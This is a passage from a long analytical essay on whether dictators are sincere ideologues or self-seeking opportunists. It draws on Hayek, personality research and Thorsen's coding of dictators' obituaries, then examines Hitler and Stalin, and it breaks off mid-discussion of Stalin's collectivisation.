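The claim about education is the weakest of the three. Hayek says only that it is probably true, and he gives no data. Educated Germans were evidently capable of agreeing on a crude creed. Nazi students took control of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler became chancellor, and several commanders of the SS killing squads held doctorates.

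Hayek credits ordinary Nazis and communists with a moral fervour like that of the great religious movements, and says many of them approved of terrible acts out of unselfish devotion. He reserves his harshest judgement for the leader's assistants, who must be "completely unprincipled and literally capable of everything". Since the leader alone decides the ends, assistants with ideals of their own would get in his way. The assistants' work includes spying, deception and cruelty, so people willing to do it are promoted. It offers little reward except the pleasure of being obeyed. The economist Frank Knight, whom Hayek cites, thought people in such posts were as unlikely to dislike power as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

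Hayek's argument shows that scruples are a disadvantage, but this is an incomplete case for opportunists because some believers have no scruples either. Hayek himself says that people who put a collective goal above everything see no limit to what they may do for it. Heinrich Himmler, one of the men he lists, ran the SS and the concentration camps, and historians generally regard him as a convinced racist ideologue. Someone who thinks mass murder is his duty may carry it out more reliably than someone who does it for a salary.

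Hayek also says little about what the leader believes. His account allows for an ideologue at the top, unprincipled assistants below him, and fervent followers below them. It is most relevant to power struggles inside a regime that already has secret police and camps, where the assistants are well placed to compete when the leader dies.

### When opportunists surround the ruler

Elgin (2024), in *The Philosophical Erosion of Authentic Belief in Ideological Dictatorships*, argues that such regimes fill up with opportunists over time. An ideological dictator begins with comrades who share his beliefs. As he gathers power, he comes to see some of them as threats and removes them, and people who only profess the ideology replace them. Elgin expects the ruler then to drift away from his own ideology and hear less of the truth, because nobody near him will object on principle.

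Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler might prefer opportunists as supporters because he can keep them loyal by paying them, while a believer may turn against him for betraying the cause, however much he pays. Elgin warns that bought support is temporary. By both accounts, it is most likely to fail when the ruler is dying or the public has turned on him, and supporters stop expecting future rewards.

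Elgin's short sketches of dictatorships give the argument mixed support. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain from 1939 to 1975, brought in technocrats, which diluted his nationalism but helped keep him in power. In Romania, Ceaușescu replaced ideologues with his relatives and fell in 1989. Enver Hoxha of Albania used purges to keep opportunists out, but Elgin thinks Hoxha's rigidity and isolation weakened the regime. Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Assad of Syria had both ideologues and opportunists around them from the start. Elgin's account of North Korea is less convincing, because Kim Il-sung purged rival communist factions and promoted many of the guerrillas who had fought beside him against Japan.

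The communist governments of Romania, Bulgaria, East Germany and Albania all lost power between 1989 and 1992, whether or not their leaders had kept opportunists out, so these sketches don't show that opportunists make a regime fragile. In most of these countries, the Soviet Union's refusal to rescue its allies probably mattered more than who was in the inner circle.

An opportunist won't necessarily succeed the ruler, either. Elgin's example of an opportunist close to Stalin is Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. After Stalin died in 1953, Beria's colleagues arrested and shot him. Nikita Khrushchev, whom many historians consider a sincere, if flexible, communist, became leader instead.

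### Do manipulative people rise?

Historical cases are easy to pick selectively. Studies of ordinary careers partly avoid this problem because they include people who never rose. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, the psychologists Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured the personalities of two groups of American undergraduates and business students, one of 457 people and the other of 214. About 14 years later, they asked the participants how much power they had in their organisations. For the smaller group, they also collected ratings from 540 coworkers. Because they measured personality before the careers began, they could rule out the possibility that power had made people nasty.

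Disagreeable people, who tended to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, gained no more power than agreeable ones. A person one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the larger study and 0.020 more in the smaller one. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error rule out an effect much above 0.15. Being moderately disagreeable didn't help either. Extraversion, by contrast, had an effect of about 0.25 in both studies.

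The coworkers' ratings help to explain the result. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between four kinds of behaviour at work and other measures in the smaller study:

| Behaviour | Power | Earlier disagreeableness | Earlier extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating people | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Building useful alliances | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Helping and caring about others | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
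| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

People who intimidated others tended to have more power, and disagreeable people were more intimidating. But disagreeable people were also less generous, and generous people tended to have more power too, so the two effects cancelled out. Building alliances had the strongest link with power, and disagreeable people were no better at it than anyone else.

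Psychopathic traits include boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy, and people can have them to a degree without being violent or ill. A 2019 meta-analysis of 92 studies by Landay, Harms and Credé found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective in the job. The link with becoming a leader was weak in men and largely absent in women, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths.

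*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of about 3,400 people, found only a slight link between psychopathic traits and the number of leadership positions someone had held. The correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in positions held. It was 0.15 for fearless boldness but only 0.05 for coldheartedness, which is closer to a lack of scruples.

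Small correlations can matter more at the extremes, such as among absolute rulers. Suppose that power and psychopathy both follow a bell curve and that the correlation of 0.13 holds at every level of power. People five standard deviations above average in power, about one in 3.5 million, would then average 0.65 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy (5 × 0.13). About a quarter of the population would score higher. So if dictators are usually far more ruthless than this, the route to dictatorship must select for ruthlessness more strongly than ordinary careers do.

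How researchers define leadership also affects the answer. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis in which more psychopathic people held more leadership positions, but their peers were no likelier to see them as informal leaders. Psychopathic people may be better at getting appointed than at winning a following, or they may exaggerate their careers. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were likelier to become leaders and that their extraversion could explain why. Most research of this kind relies on surveys in which people describe themselves at a single moment, as the review *When and Which Dark Traits Shine* notes, so it is weaker than Anderson's.

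### Offices and coups

Anderson warned that his findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, although he thought that politicians also need allies and that toxic ones might struggle to keep them (Medical Xpress, 2020). Coups and civil wars are even less like an American office, where a manager who bullies a colleague may face a complaint and can't have the colleague killed. Where violence works, intimidation could bring much more power than it did in Anderson's studies. A coup may also be over in a night, which gives people far less time to learn who is selfish than coworkers have over 14 years.

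On the other hand, conspirators trust one another with their lives, and a single informer can get them all killed. A reputation for treachery should therefore do even more harm among conspirators than at work. Anderson and colleagues tested whether disagreeable people do better in harsh, suspicious and political workplaces, the closest thing in their data to a struggle for power. Both studies' estimates pointed slightly in that direction, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

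None of these studies measured whether people believed in anything beyond their own careers. A fanatic may be as cold and combative as any careerist, and an opportunist may be charming. Mobutu, for example, was famous for giving away state money, and coworkers rating someone like him on Anderson's questionnaire could have scored him highly for helping others.

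## Have actual dictators been believers or self-seekers?

Researchers can rarely survey dictators, so they have to infer what dictators believed from what they did and what others wrote about them. Thorsen made the first systematic attempt to do this for dictators as a group. Earlier datasets recorded how rulers came to power, how long they lasted and where they had studied, but not what they wanted. Thorsen wrote long case studies of three rulers she expected to be ideological, then shorter ones of twenty chosen at random, and finally coded 297 dictators from their newspaper obituaries.

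### Acts that would make no sense for a self-seeker

Thorsen looks for behaviour that a selfish ruler would have no reason to engage in. She lists six signs that a dictator is an ideologue:

- He harms groups that clearly belong to his winning coalition.
- He helps groups that clearly can't affect his hold on power.
- He relies on a larger coalition than he needs.
- He leaves office when he could safely have stayed, and takes no fortune with him.
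- He has a low or moderate income and does not steal from the state.
- He uses far more violence than he needs to stay in power. (This applies only if his creed excludes some group.)

A ruler's treatment of other people counts only if it fits the creed he professes. Hugo Chávez, for example, fought for the rights of indigenous Venezuelans, who were about 2% of the population and could do little to keep him in office. This counts as helping outsiders because it fits his socialism. A ruler who drops old allies because he has found new ones isn't harming his coalition in Thorsen's sense, since he no longer needs the old ones.

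She weighs the signs with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a dictator is strongly ideological. Let *c* be the chance that an ideologue would show the sign, and *f* the chance that a self-seeker would show it anyway. If the dictator shows it, the new probability is

*(p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

For the random sample, Thorsen set *p* at only 20%, partly because most scholars assume that dictators are selfish. For harming one's own coalition, she put *c* between 33% and 67% and *f* at 5% or less. If *c* is 50% and *f* is 5%, finding one such act raises the probability that a dictator is an ideologue from 20% to 71%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 96%. Looking for the act and not finding it lowers the probability only to about 12%, because half of all ideologues wouldn't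 have done it either.

These results depend heavily on *f*. If one self-seeker in five would harm his own coalition, perhaps because he misjudged whom he needed, a single such act would raise the probability to only 38%. Thorsen's values are based on the assumption that dictators are roughly rational about such things. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, reviews work from 2018 to 2025 on elites in autocracies and notes a growing interest in contingency, routine and non-rational decisions. The more a dictator's choices result from these, the less the odd ones reveal about his beliefs. A modest income is also weak evidence of belief, because a self-seeker may want power and not care about money.

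Her three long case studies were of Lee Kuan Yew, Pol Pot and Julius Nyerere, the socialist who led Tanzania until 1985. She was more than 95% confident that each was an ideologue, and the result held when she assumed self-seekers would show each sign more often. But the calculation treats the signs as independent, and she concedes that they aren't for Pol Pot, whose killings count under more than one of them. She also chose these men because they looked like ideologues, so the cases show that ideological dictators exist but not how common they are.

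### Twenty dictators at random

To find out how common they are, Thorsen drew twenty names from a list of dictators who had ruled for at least six months at some point between the Second World War and 2008. She scored each from 1, strongly self-interested, to 5, strongly ideological:

| Score | Dictators |
|---|---|
| 5 | Al-Iryani (North Yemen), Lanusse (Argentina), Lee (Singapore), Mahathir (Malaysia), Park (South Korea), Souvanna Phouma (Laos), Touré (Mali), Wangchuck (Bhutan) |
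| 4 | Caetano (Portugal), Figueiredo (Brazil), Gierek (Poland), Tito (Yugoslavia) |
| 3 | Bainimarama (Fiji), Buyoya (Burundi) |
| 2 | Kolingba (Central African Republic), Zhivkov (Bulgaria) |
| 1 | Abacha (Nigeria), Abdallah (Comoros), Batista (Cuba), Mobutu (Zaire) |

Of the 20 dictators, 12 (60%) were mainly ideological, six (30%) were mainly self-interested and two (10%) were mixed. With only 20 cases, the true share of ideologues could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The Bayesian calculation gives a similar result, rating 11 of the 12 ideologues as more likely than not to be strongly ideological. It gave the twelfth, Edward Gierek, only a 42% chance, although Thorsen scored him 4 in her overall judgement.

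Some of the high scores rest on striking evidence. Abdul Rahman al-Iryani spent 15 years in prison for opposing the imam who ruled Yemen, and was minutes from execution when the imam pardoned him. Once in power, he appointed a leftist prime minister who had no following of his own, which angered Saudi Arabia and the tribal sheikhs who largely controlled the army. Marcello Caetano kept fighting to keep Portugal's African colonies after many of his own supporters had turned against the policy.

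Tito is harder to classify. He lived in great luxury, which lowered his score, but he had risked his life as a communist organiser and a partisan. After he defied Stalin in 1948, he faced an economic blockade and a Soviet-sponsored assassination attempt. Thorsen treats his defiance as evidence of belief, since submitting to Stalin would have been safer. But Tito might have defied Stalin simply because he hated taking orders.

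Several of the men who scored 5 were nowhere near absolute power. Souvanna Phouma was prime minister of a country in civil war. Amadou Touré overthrew Mali's military ruler in 1991, organised elections in which he didn't stand, and handed over power the next year. Thorsen counts him as ideological because he put his country's interests above his own, and she thinks he belongs to a distinct group of officers who take power to restore order and then hand government back to civilians. It is doubtful that Touré was an ideologue in the narrower sense of someone whose main aim is to make society fit a creed. The sample is therefore weaker evidence that most dictators were ideologues than that many wanted more than wealth and power.

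### What the obituaries say

The largest part of Thorsen's study covers 297 dead dictators who held power at some point between 1945 and 2008. She read 695 obituaries of them, mainly from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Independent* and *The Guardian*, and scored each man's motives on a new scale:

| Score | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very self-interested | Marcos, Mobutu, Kim Jong-il |
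| 1 | Relatively self-interested | Suharto, Ceaușescu, Kim Il-sung |
| 2 | Relatively ideological | Franco, Pinochet, Brezhnev |
| 3 | Very ideological | Pol Pot, Nasser, Nyerere |

She scored 25% of dictators as very ideological and 44% as relatively ideological. The middle scores also cover rulers whose motives were mixed or unclear, so the two figures together don't show that more than two-thirds were believers. One of these rulers was Sheikh Isa of Bahrain. An obituary described him as genuinely eager for his people's welfare, but Bahrain was so rich that he rarely had to choose between their welfare and his own. The 25% is a better estimate of how many dictators were clearly driven by something beyond themselves.

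Thorsen also counted direct statements about motive in the dictators' obituaries. For 43% of the dictators, she found at least one statement that pointed to ideology, and for 16%, at least one that pointed to power, wealth or opportunism. Her definition of ideology is again broad. An obituary only had to mention that the man was visionary or cared about a large part of his people, so a kindly conservative with no programme could count as ideological.

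Other facts about the dictators' lives fit her scores fairly well. Rulers she scored as more ideological were less likely to have stolen public money (a correlation of 0.66) and more likely to have lived modestly (0.68). Of the 119 whose lifestyle the obituaries described, more than 29% had lived modestly. But one person coded all of this from the same texts, so an obituary that praised a man's simple house could also have raised his ideology score.

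To check her own reading, Thorsen had a second coder rate 50 of the dictators. The coder mostly agreed with her but rated some as more selfish, usually because they had been ruthless. She also found that in-depth studies of 15 of the men gave similar results to their obituaries. Russian and Brazilian obituaries of a handful of dictators made them look slightly more ideological than Western ones did, so there is little sign that Western writers exaggerated the dictators' beliefs.

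Whether a dictator looks like a believer or a self-seeker can depend heavily on the source, as with Idi Amin of Uganda. The Ugandans Thorsen interviewed loathed him but thought he was sincerely patriotic, and she treats their view as strong evidence because they had no reason to flatter him. In the obituary data, however, he appears relatively self-interested.

Ideological rulers were most common from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, when many colonies gained independence under the people who had fought for it. A sample that began in 1990 would probably contain fewer of them. Each ruler also counts once, so Lanusse's two years in Argentina weigh as much as Mobutu's 32 in Zaire.

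Everyone in the data had already won, so the figures describe shares of winners and not chances of winning.

### Rulers who took the hard road

Thorsen argues that she found so many believers because people who want wealth have safer ways to get it than climbing to the top of an autocracy. If that is right, ideologues should be most common among rulers whose climb was hardest. She ranked five routes to power from easiest to hardest: inheriting it, rising within the existing regime, coming from the military, coming from the opposition, and fighting as a guerrilla.

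Each step up this scale went with a score 0.11 points higher on the 0–3 scale of ideological motivation, or about 0.4 points from the easiest road to the hardest. But the link is no longer statistically clear when Thorsen accounts for either the previous dictator's motives or his road to power, though it partly reappears when she accounts for both. It disappears when she uses direct statements from the obituaries instead of her own overall judgement.

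One reason is that men who rose through the existing regime were more ideological than she had predicted. She suggests that people who enter politics for the money may stop at a comfortable post and leave the last, most dangerous step to others. The categories are also crude. The only two men counted as former guerrillas in the random sample of twenty are Tito, who led partisans against the Germans, and Lee Kuan Yew, a lawyer who never fought in a guerrilla war.

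A prison record is a better guide to a dictator's motives. Dictators who had been jailed before they took office, other than briefly for minor offences, scored 0.54 points higher than the rest, or about 2.3 against 1.7. The gap shrinks to 0.37 after accounting for the previous dictator's motives and prison record, but remains statistically significant. Thorsen's measure of rebel activity that demanded personal sacrifice gives similar results, and the jailed rulers also tended to be less corrupt.

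The gap has at least three possible explanations. Believers may be more willing to risk prison, which is Thorsen's selection argument. Prison may also turn people into believers by giving them a grievance and years with others who share it. Or an obituary writer who learns that a man spent ten years in a cell for his party may assume that he believed in it. The prison measure could also include a selfish officer who went to jail because his first coup failed. Thorsen expects both selection and experience to matter, but her data can't separate them.

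In either case, the evidence suggests that the winners of long, dangerous struggles for power are more likely to be believers. Coups are different, because a plotter with troops may need to be brave for only one night. In Thorsen's data, rulers with a military career scored 0.28 points lower than others. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) reports research that found that career pressure, not ideology, drove officers' decisions to protect or overthrow dictators. That research is more about the officers who decide whether a coup succeeds than the man who becomes president, but it suggests that a plotter doesn't need to share their beliefs if he can offer them promotion.

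### The least checked rulers

The pattern reverses when Thorsen examines how much power rulers held in office instead of how they got there. She compared her motive scores with the index of personalism, which measures a dictator's own control over appointments and armed forces. A dictator at 1 on the index would score, on average, 1.17 points lower on ideological motivation than one at 0. Few rulers are at either extreme, so a more realistic comparison is between a dictator at 0.25, who would score about 2.0 on average, and one at 0.75, who would score about 1.4.

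This result is more robust than the one for the five roads. It holds when she uses the level of personalism in a ruler's last year instead of his average, and when she uses the obituaries' direct statements. Accounting for how long a ruler held power makes almost no difference. The drop is still 0.95 when she also accounts for the previous dictator's motives and personalism.

So believers seem to do better at reaching office by difficult routes, while self-seekers are more common among leaders who go on to free themselves from all control. The link between self-seeking and personalism is more relevant to who wins absolute power, because a guerrilla leader who takes the capital but then shares power with his party's central committee does not have absolute power.

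Some of the link may come from the way Thorsen scored the men. She gave Leonid Brezhnev a 2 instead of a 3 partly because the obituaries' account of how he centralised power hinted that he enjoyed having it. If gathering power makes a ruler look selfish to his obituary writer or to the scorer, personalism will be linked to measured self-interest even if believers gather as much power as self-seekers. Thorsen tried to judge motives separately, and the effect is probably too small to explain the whole link, but these data can't show how large it is.

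### Do believers stop when they have enough?

Thorsen thinks the link exists because the two types want power for different reasons. A believer needs power to carry out his programme, so once he is reasonably safe he spends his time and money on that programme. A ruler who values power for itself never reaches that point. On this view, a self-seeker's motives shape the regime rather than the other way round.

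If she is right, personalism should level off under believers after their early years in office but keep rising under self-seekers. Testing this would require following each ruler year by year. Thorsen's comparisons use one figure for each reign, either the average or the final year's, so a believer who stopped gathering power would have the same low figure as one whose colleagues had stopped him.

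The second possibility is plausible because ideologues often come to power at the head of a party that existed before they led it, and that party can restrain them. In Thorsen's data, rulers of party-based dictatorships were the most ideological and personalist rulers the least. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that revolutionary regimes which survive violent counterattacks emerge with a united elite, a loyal army and few organised rivals. Such a regime is very hard to overthrow from outside, but its founder may have to share power with veterans who have an equal claim to it.

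Individual cases point both ways. Alejandro Lanusse, the Argentine general, had several chances to gather more power than he did, which fits Thorsen's explanation. But he wanted to return the country to elected government, so he had little use for unlimited power. Park Chung-hee, who also scored 5, imposed martial law in South Korea in 1972 and tightened his control over the elite. He used that control to push heavy industry and does not seem to have enriched himself. He may have felt unsafe because his popularity had been falling, but he kept gathering power. Thorsen also notes that Park and António de Oliveira Salazar of Portugal were in the top quarter of dictators for personalism, and that Nyerere was on the edge of it in his last years. None of the three was personally corrupt, and all lived modestly.

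How much power a believer considers enough presumably depends on his programme. An officer who wants to hold an election needs control of the army for a year or two. Pol Pot wanted to empty the cities and remake society, and it is hard to imagine how much power would have been enough for him. Thorsen's explanation is therefore most convincing for believers with limited aims. If it holds only for them, the few believers who acquire absolute power will tend to be those with the most demanding creeds, and an average across all believers will hide this.

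### Does power change what they want?

Thorsen found little sign that unchecked power turns believers into self-seekers, which is another possible explanation for the link. In 89% of cases, the obituaries showed no marked change of motive during the dictator's time in office. About 5% of the dictators became substantially more self-interested, and fewer than 1% became more ideological. Another 4% switched ideologies, usually to a milder version of the first, and slightly more than 1% developed a mental illness. Among the twenty in the random sample, only Pierre Buyoya of Burundi seemed to change significantly.

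The true number of changes is probably higher. Some obituaries are only about 500 words long, and a writer with so little space is likely to describe a ruler's character as unchanging. A gradual change is also easy to miss, especially when the ruler keeps using the same slogans. Even so, corruption in office could account for most of the link between personalism and self-interest only if a great many changes had been missed.

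A leader's behaviour can change a good deal while his motives stay the same. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola promised to step down but changed his mind in 2001, just as the former president of neighbouring Zambia lost his immunity and faced prosecution. Oxford University Press (2024) describes a model by the economist Kaushik Basu in which a leader's misdeeds accumulate in office, so leaving becomes more dangerous the longer he stays. A believer who stayed for this reason would look to outsiders much like a man who had stopped believing, and after twenty years he might be unsure of his own motives.

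### Other data and the present

Other datasets cover related questions, but none of them measures sincerity. The political scientist Bastian Herre has classified the economic ideology of heads of government worldwide since 1945 as left, centre or right. This shows what a leader stood for, but an opportunist who joined a socialist party would also count as left-wing. Jeff Colgan's data on revolutionary leaders identify people who took power outside the normal rules and then transformed their country's institutions. These data come closer to measuring sincerity, since someone who only wanted to be rich would seldom do this, but a ruler may also transform institutions because they limit his power.

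Data on leaders' backgrounds also have problems. Thorsen found that one widely used dataset, LEAD, wrongly recorded Mobutu and Batista as having university degrees. Its definition of rebel activity was so loose that it covered almost two-thirds of her random sample. Another dataset counted Mobutu as an independence fighter, although he joined only towards the end and never fought at the front. Errors like these matter a great deal in a sample of twenty, and they tend to blur the difference between people who took real risks and people who joined late.

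Thorsen's figures may also overstate how many of today's dictators are believers. In Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen observes that personalist dictatorships have become more widespread. The article lists Russia, North Korea, Venezuela and China among them, and includes China because Xi Jinping leads the state, the military and the Communist Party and has built a cult around himself. If personalism still goes with self-interest, believers should be rarer among current dictators than among those who died before 2020. This inference rests on an average, however, so it can't establish what any one ruler wants.

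Xi and Vladimir Putin are hard to classify for another reason. Blinova, a doctoral student in political science, argues that both want a place in history and that each connects his greatness with his country's recovery. The wish to be remembered is a desire for status, which would make them opportunists. But a leader who wants future generations to admire him for restoring a great nation also has to care what happens to it, and may make sacrifices for it that Mobutu would never have considered.

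## Were Hitler, Stalin and Mao ideologues or opportunists?

Hitler, Stalin and Mao came closer to absolute power than almost any other modern rulers. Historians have studied them far more thoroughly than Thorsen could study any of her 297 dictators, yet serious writers have described each of them both as a believer and as a man who only wanted power. As in Thorsen's study, the most useful evidence comes from decisions that an ideologue and an opportunist would have made differently in the same position.

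### How historians changed their minds about Hitler

The British historian Alan Bullock published a major biography of Hitler in 1952. In The Daily Beast's *Ron Rosenbaum on Hitler, Hollywood, and Quantifying Evil* (2014), the journalist Ron Rosenbaum says that Bullock at the time saw Hitler as a cynic who used antisemitism to whip up crowds but didn't believe in it.

Hugh Trevor-Roper, another British historian, soon disagreed in his introduction to *Hitler's Secret Conversations* (1953), a record of Hitler's mealtime talk from 1941 onwards. He found a crude but systematic theory of history in the conversations. Hitler thought that Western civilisation was dying as Rome had died, and that the age of sea empires was over because roads, railways and aircraft had made it easier to cross continents. He believed that either the Russians or the Germans would build the great land empire that came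 next, so Germany had to conquer the east. Trevor-Roper argued that Hitler had held this view since at least 1923. The Spectator's *Re-issue* (1962) quotes, against Bullock, Trevor-Roper's doubt that a "shifty scatter-brained charlatan" could have done what Hitler did.

Some of Trevor-Roper's evidence now looks weak. He trusted Hermann Rauschning's account of conversations with Hitler in the early 1930s, which many historians now think Rauschning largely made up. The English text of the table talk was also translated from a French version instead of the German original. Better evidence appeared in 1961, when scholars published a second book that Hitler wrote in 1928, after his party won less than 3% of the vote. It sets out the same plans for conquest. Hitler may once have meant to publish it, but if he had used ideas only to win votes, he would have had little reason to write them out at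 length and then leave them in a safe.

Bullock gradually came to see Hitler as both an ideologue and an opportunist. Bullock (1965), in *The War That Had To Be*, called Hitler's career remarkable for both its opportunism and its consistency. In a lecture reprinted in *The Origins Of The Second World War*, he went further and argued that Hitler was fanatical and cynical at once. Hitler could improvise because he knew what he wanted to achieve. After his failed coup of 1923, for instance, he stayed within the letter of the law because another armed rising would have set his party against the army. Later, while he was still weak, he also calmed foreign governments by talking of peace and national self-determination.

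Much later, Bullock told Rosenbaum that Hitler was an actor who had become possessed by his own act. That is a different claim, because it suggests that success led Hitler to believe in his mission. It may explain why he refused to let his armies retreat later in the war, but not the book he wrote in 1928, before he had much success.

A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case for Hitler as a pure opportunist in foreign policy in 1961, arguing that he had only vague notions of expansion and took what weak opponents offered him. Kershaw, in *The Crises of 1938*, reports that most historians now reject this. They accept that Hitler had no detailed programme, but they think two distant goals, removing the Jews and taking land in the east, gave his rule a consistent direction.

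### Russia and the Holocaust

In June 1941 Hitler attacked the Soviet Union, which had been sending him raw materials under the pact of 1939. He already dominated continental Europe, but Britain was still undefeated. Bullock argues that an ordinary conqueror would have stopped to enjoy what he had won or concentrated on Britain, and that only Hitler thought of attacking Russia.

The second point is exaggerated, because the army's chief of staff began studying a campaign in the east in the summer of 1940, before Hitler told him to. Hitler also had strategic reasons, since he thought Britain was holding out in the hope of Soviet help and he disliked depending on Stalin for supplies. Bullock himself points out that Hitler was so sure of winning within four or five months that his army went without winter clothing. An overconfident opportunist might have made the same gamble for oil and grain.

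Hitler's plans for the conquered territory are harder to explain as opportunism. Many Ukrainians and other Soviet citizens hated Stalin, and some at first welcomed the Germans. An opportunist would have tried to recruit them. In the lecture *Ian Kershaw on Hitler's Place In History*, Kershaw describes an SS plan to deport 31 million people, mostly Slavs, from the new German lands over 25 years. The planners expected few of them to survive for long. Such plans gave people in the east a strong reason to fight for Stalin.

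The murder of the Jews is the best test of the two hypotheses. An opportunist who needed weapons would have kept skilled Jewish workers alive at least until he had won the war. In late 1941 the army complained that the killings were depriving its arms plants and repair shops around the Baltic of workers it couldn't replace. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers* shows that Hinrich Lohse, the Nazi official in charge of the region, asked the SS and police to spare these workers for the time being. He had also asked Berlin whether he should have Jews killed regardless of the needs of war production. The ministry in Berlin replied on 18 December that, in principle, economic considerations should not count, according to Yad Vashem's *Letters concerning Final Solution*.

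Historians disagree about how much the genocide hurt Germany's war effort. Pasher, in *Holocaust versus Wehrmacht*, blames it for a major share of the army's supply problems. Peter Hayes holds that it did not divert resources from the war, according to the Jewish Book Council's review, *Why Explaining the Holocaust*. Hayes's view seems more plausible on transport, since the railways often rescheduled deportation trains because of wartime conditions. But the argument about motive does not depend on who is right, because an opportunist would have gained little from the genocide that he couldn't have got by robbing the Jews and forcing them to work. It could hardly have been meant to win over crowds either, because the regime tried to keep the killing secret.

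The reply to Lohse came from a ministry, not from Hitler, and Nazi officials often acted on their own initiative in the hope of pleasing him. Some historians have called him a weak dictator who could not control the institutions around him. Peter Longerich rejects that view in his biography, as Overy explains in *The Great Dictator*, and Kershaw points out that Hitler repeated his threat to annihilate Europe's Jews more than a dozen times between 1941 and 1945. The night before he killed himself, he was still urging Germans to keep up the fight against the Jews.

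Hitler's refusal to make peace in 1945, when Himmler, Göring and others wanted to negotiate, is much weaker evidence of ideological belief than the genocide. Kershaw thinks Hitler was determined to avoid another surrender like that of 1918, but he also notes that Hitler could not have survived a settlement. Hitler therefore had nothing to gain from peace, and might have fought on whatever he believed.

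### How Stalin beat the other Bolsheviks

The leading contenders to succeed Lenin were all longtime revolutionaries who professed the same ideology, so neither real nor apparent conviction gave any of them a clear advantage.

Lenin made Stalin general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922 and had a disabling stroke the following month. The post let Stalin's office assign officials throughout the country, though it looked administrative. The office made about 10,000 assignments in the first year. According to the Hoover Institution, Stalin also organised the meetings of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party, and controlled its agenda.

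Appointments mattered because local party secretaries had great influence over who went to the party's congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the general secretary. A general secretary who picked the local secretaries was therefore helping to pick the people who could dismiss him.

Lenin appears to have seen the danger. A document from the winter of 1922–23, known as his testament, warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and advised the party to remove him. Stephen Kotkin, an American biographer of Stalin, suspects that Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, wrote it, partly because Lenin's secretaries didn't log the dictation in the usual way. Most historians still accept it. Senior delegates heard it in May 1924, four months after Lenin died, but Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin to keep his job because they were more afraid of Trotsky. Stalin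 then defeated his colleagues in turn:

| Period | Stalin's main allies | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–25 | Zinoviev, Kamenev | Trotsky | Trotsky lost control of the armed forces |
| 1925–27 | Bukharin, Rykov | Zinoviev and Kamenev, later joined by Trotsky | The party expelled all three |
| 1928–29 | Molotov and other loyalists | Bukharin, Rykov, Tomsky | Bukharin lost his Politburo seat |

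The party congress of December 1925 shows how much local control counted. Zinoviev ran the party in Leningrad, and its delegates supported him. Kamenev was a leading figure in Moscow, but the city's party secretary had sided with Stalin, and so did its delegates. The congress backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to 65. The split between the two cities presumably had more to do with who ran each local party than with what its members believed.

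The historian James Harris doubts that Stalin simply filled the party with his own men, because Stalin's office was too overworked to vet so many people. He thinks local secretaries supported Stalin because the opposition's demands for open debate threatened their jobs. On either account, Stalin won by serving the interests of office-holders, much as selectorate theory would predict. But he still had to look like a believer, because a leader whom the party thought indifferent to communism would have had little chance. He gave lectures on Leninism in 1924 and presented himself as Lenin's faithful pupil.

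Conviction may even have held Trotsky back. He led the armed forces until January 1925 but never tried to use them against his rivals, and he told the 1924 congress that nobody could be right against the party. Someone who thinks a party is the only instrument of history will find it hard to fight the man who controls it. But Trotsky was also a poor politician who neglected allies, and he was often ill, so his principles don't fully explain his defeat.

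### What did Stalin want?

The succession struggle doesn't reveal Stalin's motives, because both an ideologue and an opportunist would have wanted to control appointments. Trotsky portrayed him as a mediocrity raised up by the party machine. In this account, officials tired of revolution wanted security and privileges, and Stalin gave them both. Trotsky had an obvious interest in explaining his defeat by Stalin this way. Thorsen also judges that power drove Stalin.

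Kotkin drew the opposite conclusion from the Soviet archives. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that Stalin and other communists spoke the same way in private as in public, and that Stalin held his convictions deeply. Earlier biographers could not have checked this. *Hitler and Stalin*, a 1991 review in the London Review of Books, said that most of the essential documents on Stalin's years in power were still missing.

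The archives are less conclusive than they seem. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, points out that Stalin's public statements were often deliberately misleading and that he carefully crafted the personal archive he left. His closed meetings were with senior communists, and an opportunist who needed their support would have kept up the act in front of them. Kotkin's evidence counts more against the idea that the whole leadership was cynical than against the idea that Stalin alone was, because if they had all been cynical, someone would probably have dropped the language of Marxism in those meetings.

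Both sides also care about what Stalin's motives imply for socialism, because communism shares the blame for what he did if he was sincere, while its defenders can disown him if he wasn't. The World Socialist Web Site (2015), which follows Trotsky, objects to Kotkin's picture of Stalin as a consistent Marxist and Lenin's true disciple. Jacobin's *Stephen Kotkin's Stalin Is a Distorting Mirror of the Russian Revolution* (2020) accuses Kotkin of trying to use Stalin's crimes to discredit socialism.

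Forced collectivisation is the best test of the two views. In 1929, having already beaten his main rivals, Stalin began to drive the peasants, about four-fifths of the population, into collective farms. An opportunist in his position could have paid more for grain, or taken it by force in bad years, without starting a conflict with most of the country. A communist who thought private farming would always lead to capitalism had a reason to abolish it.

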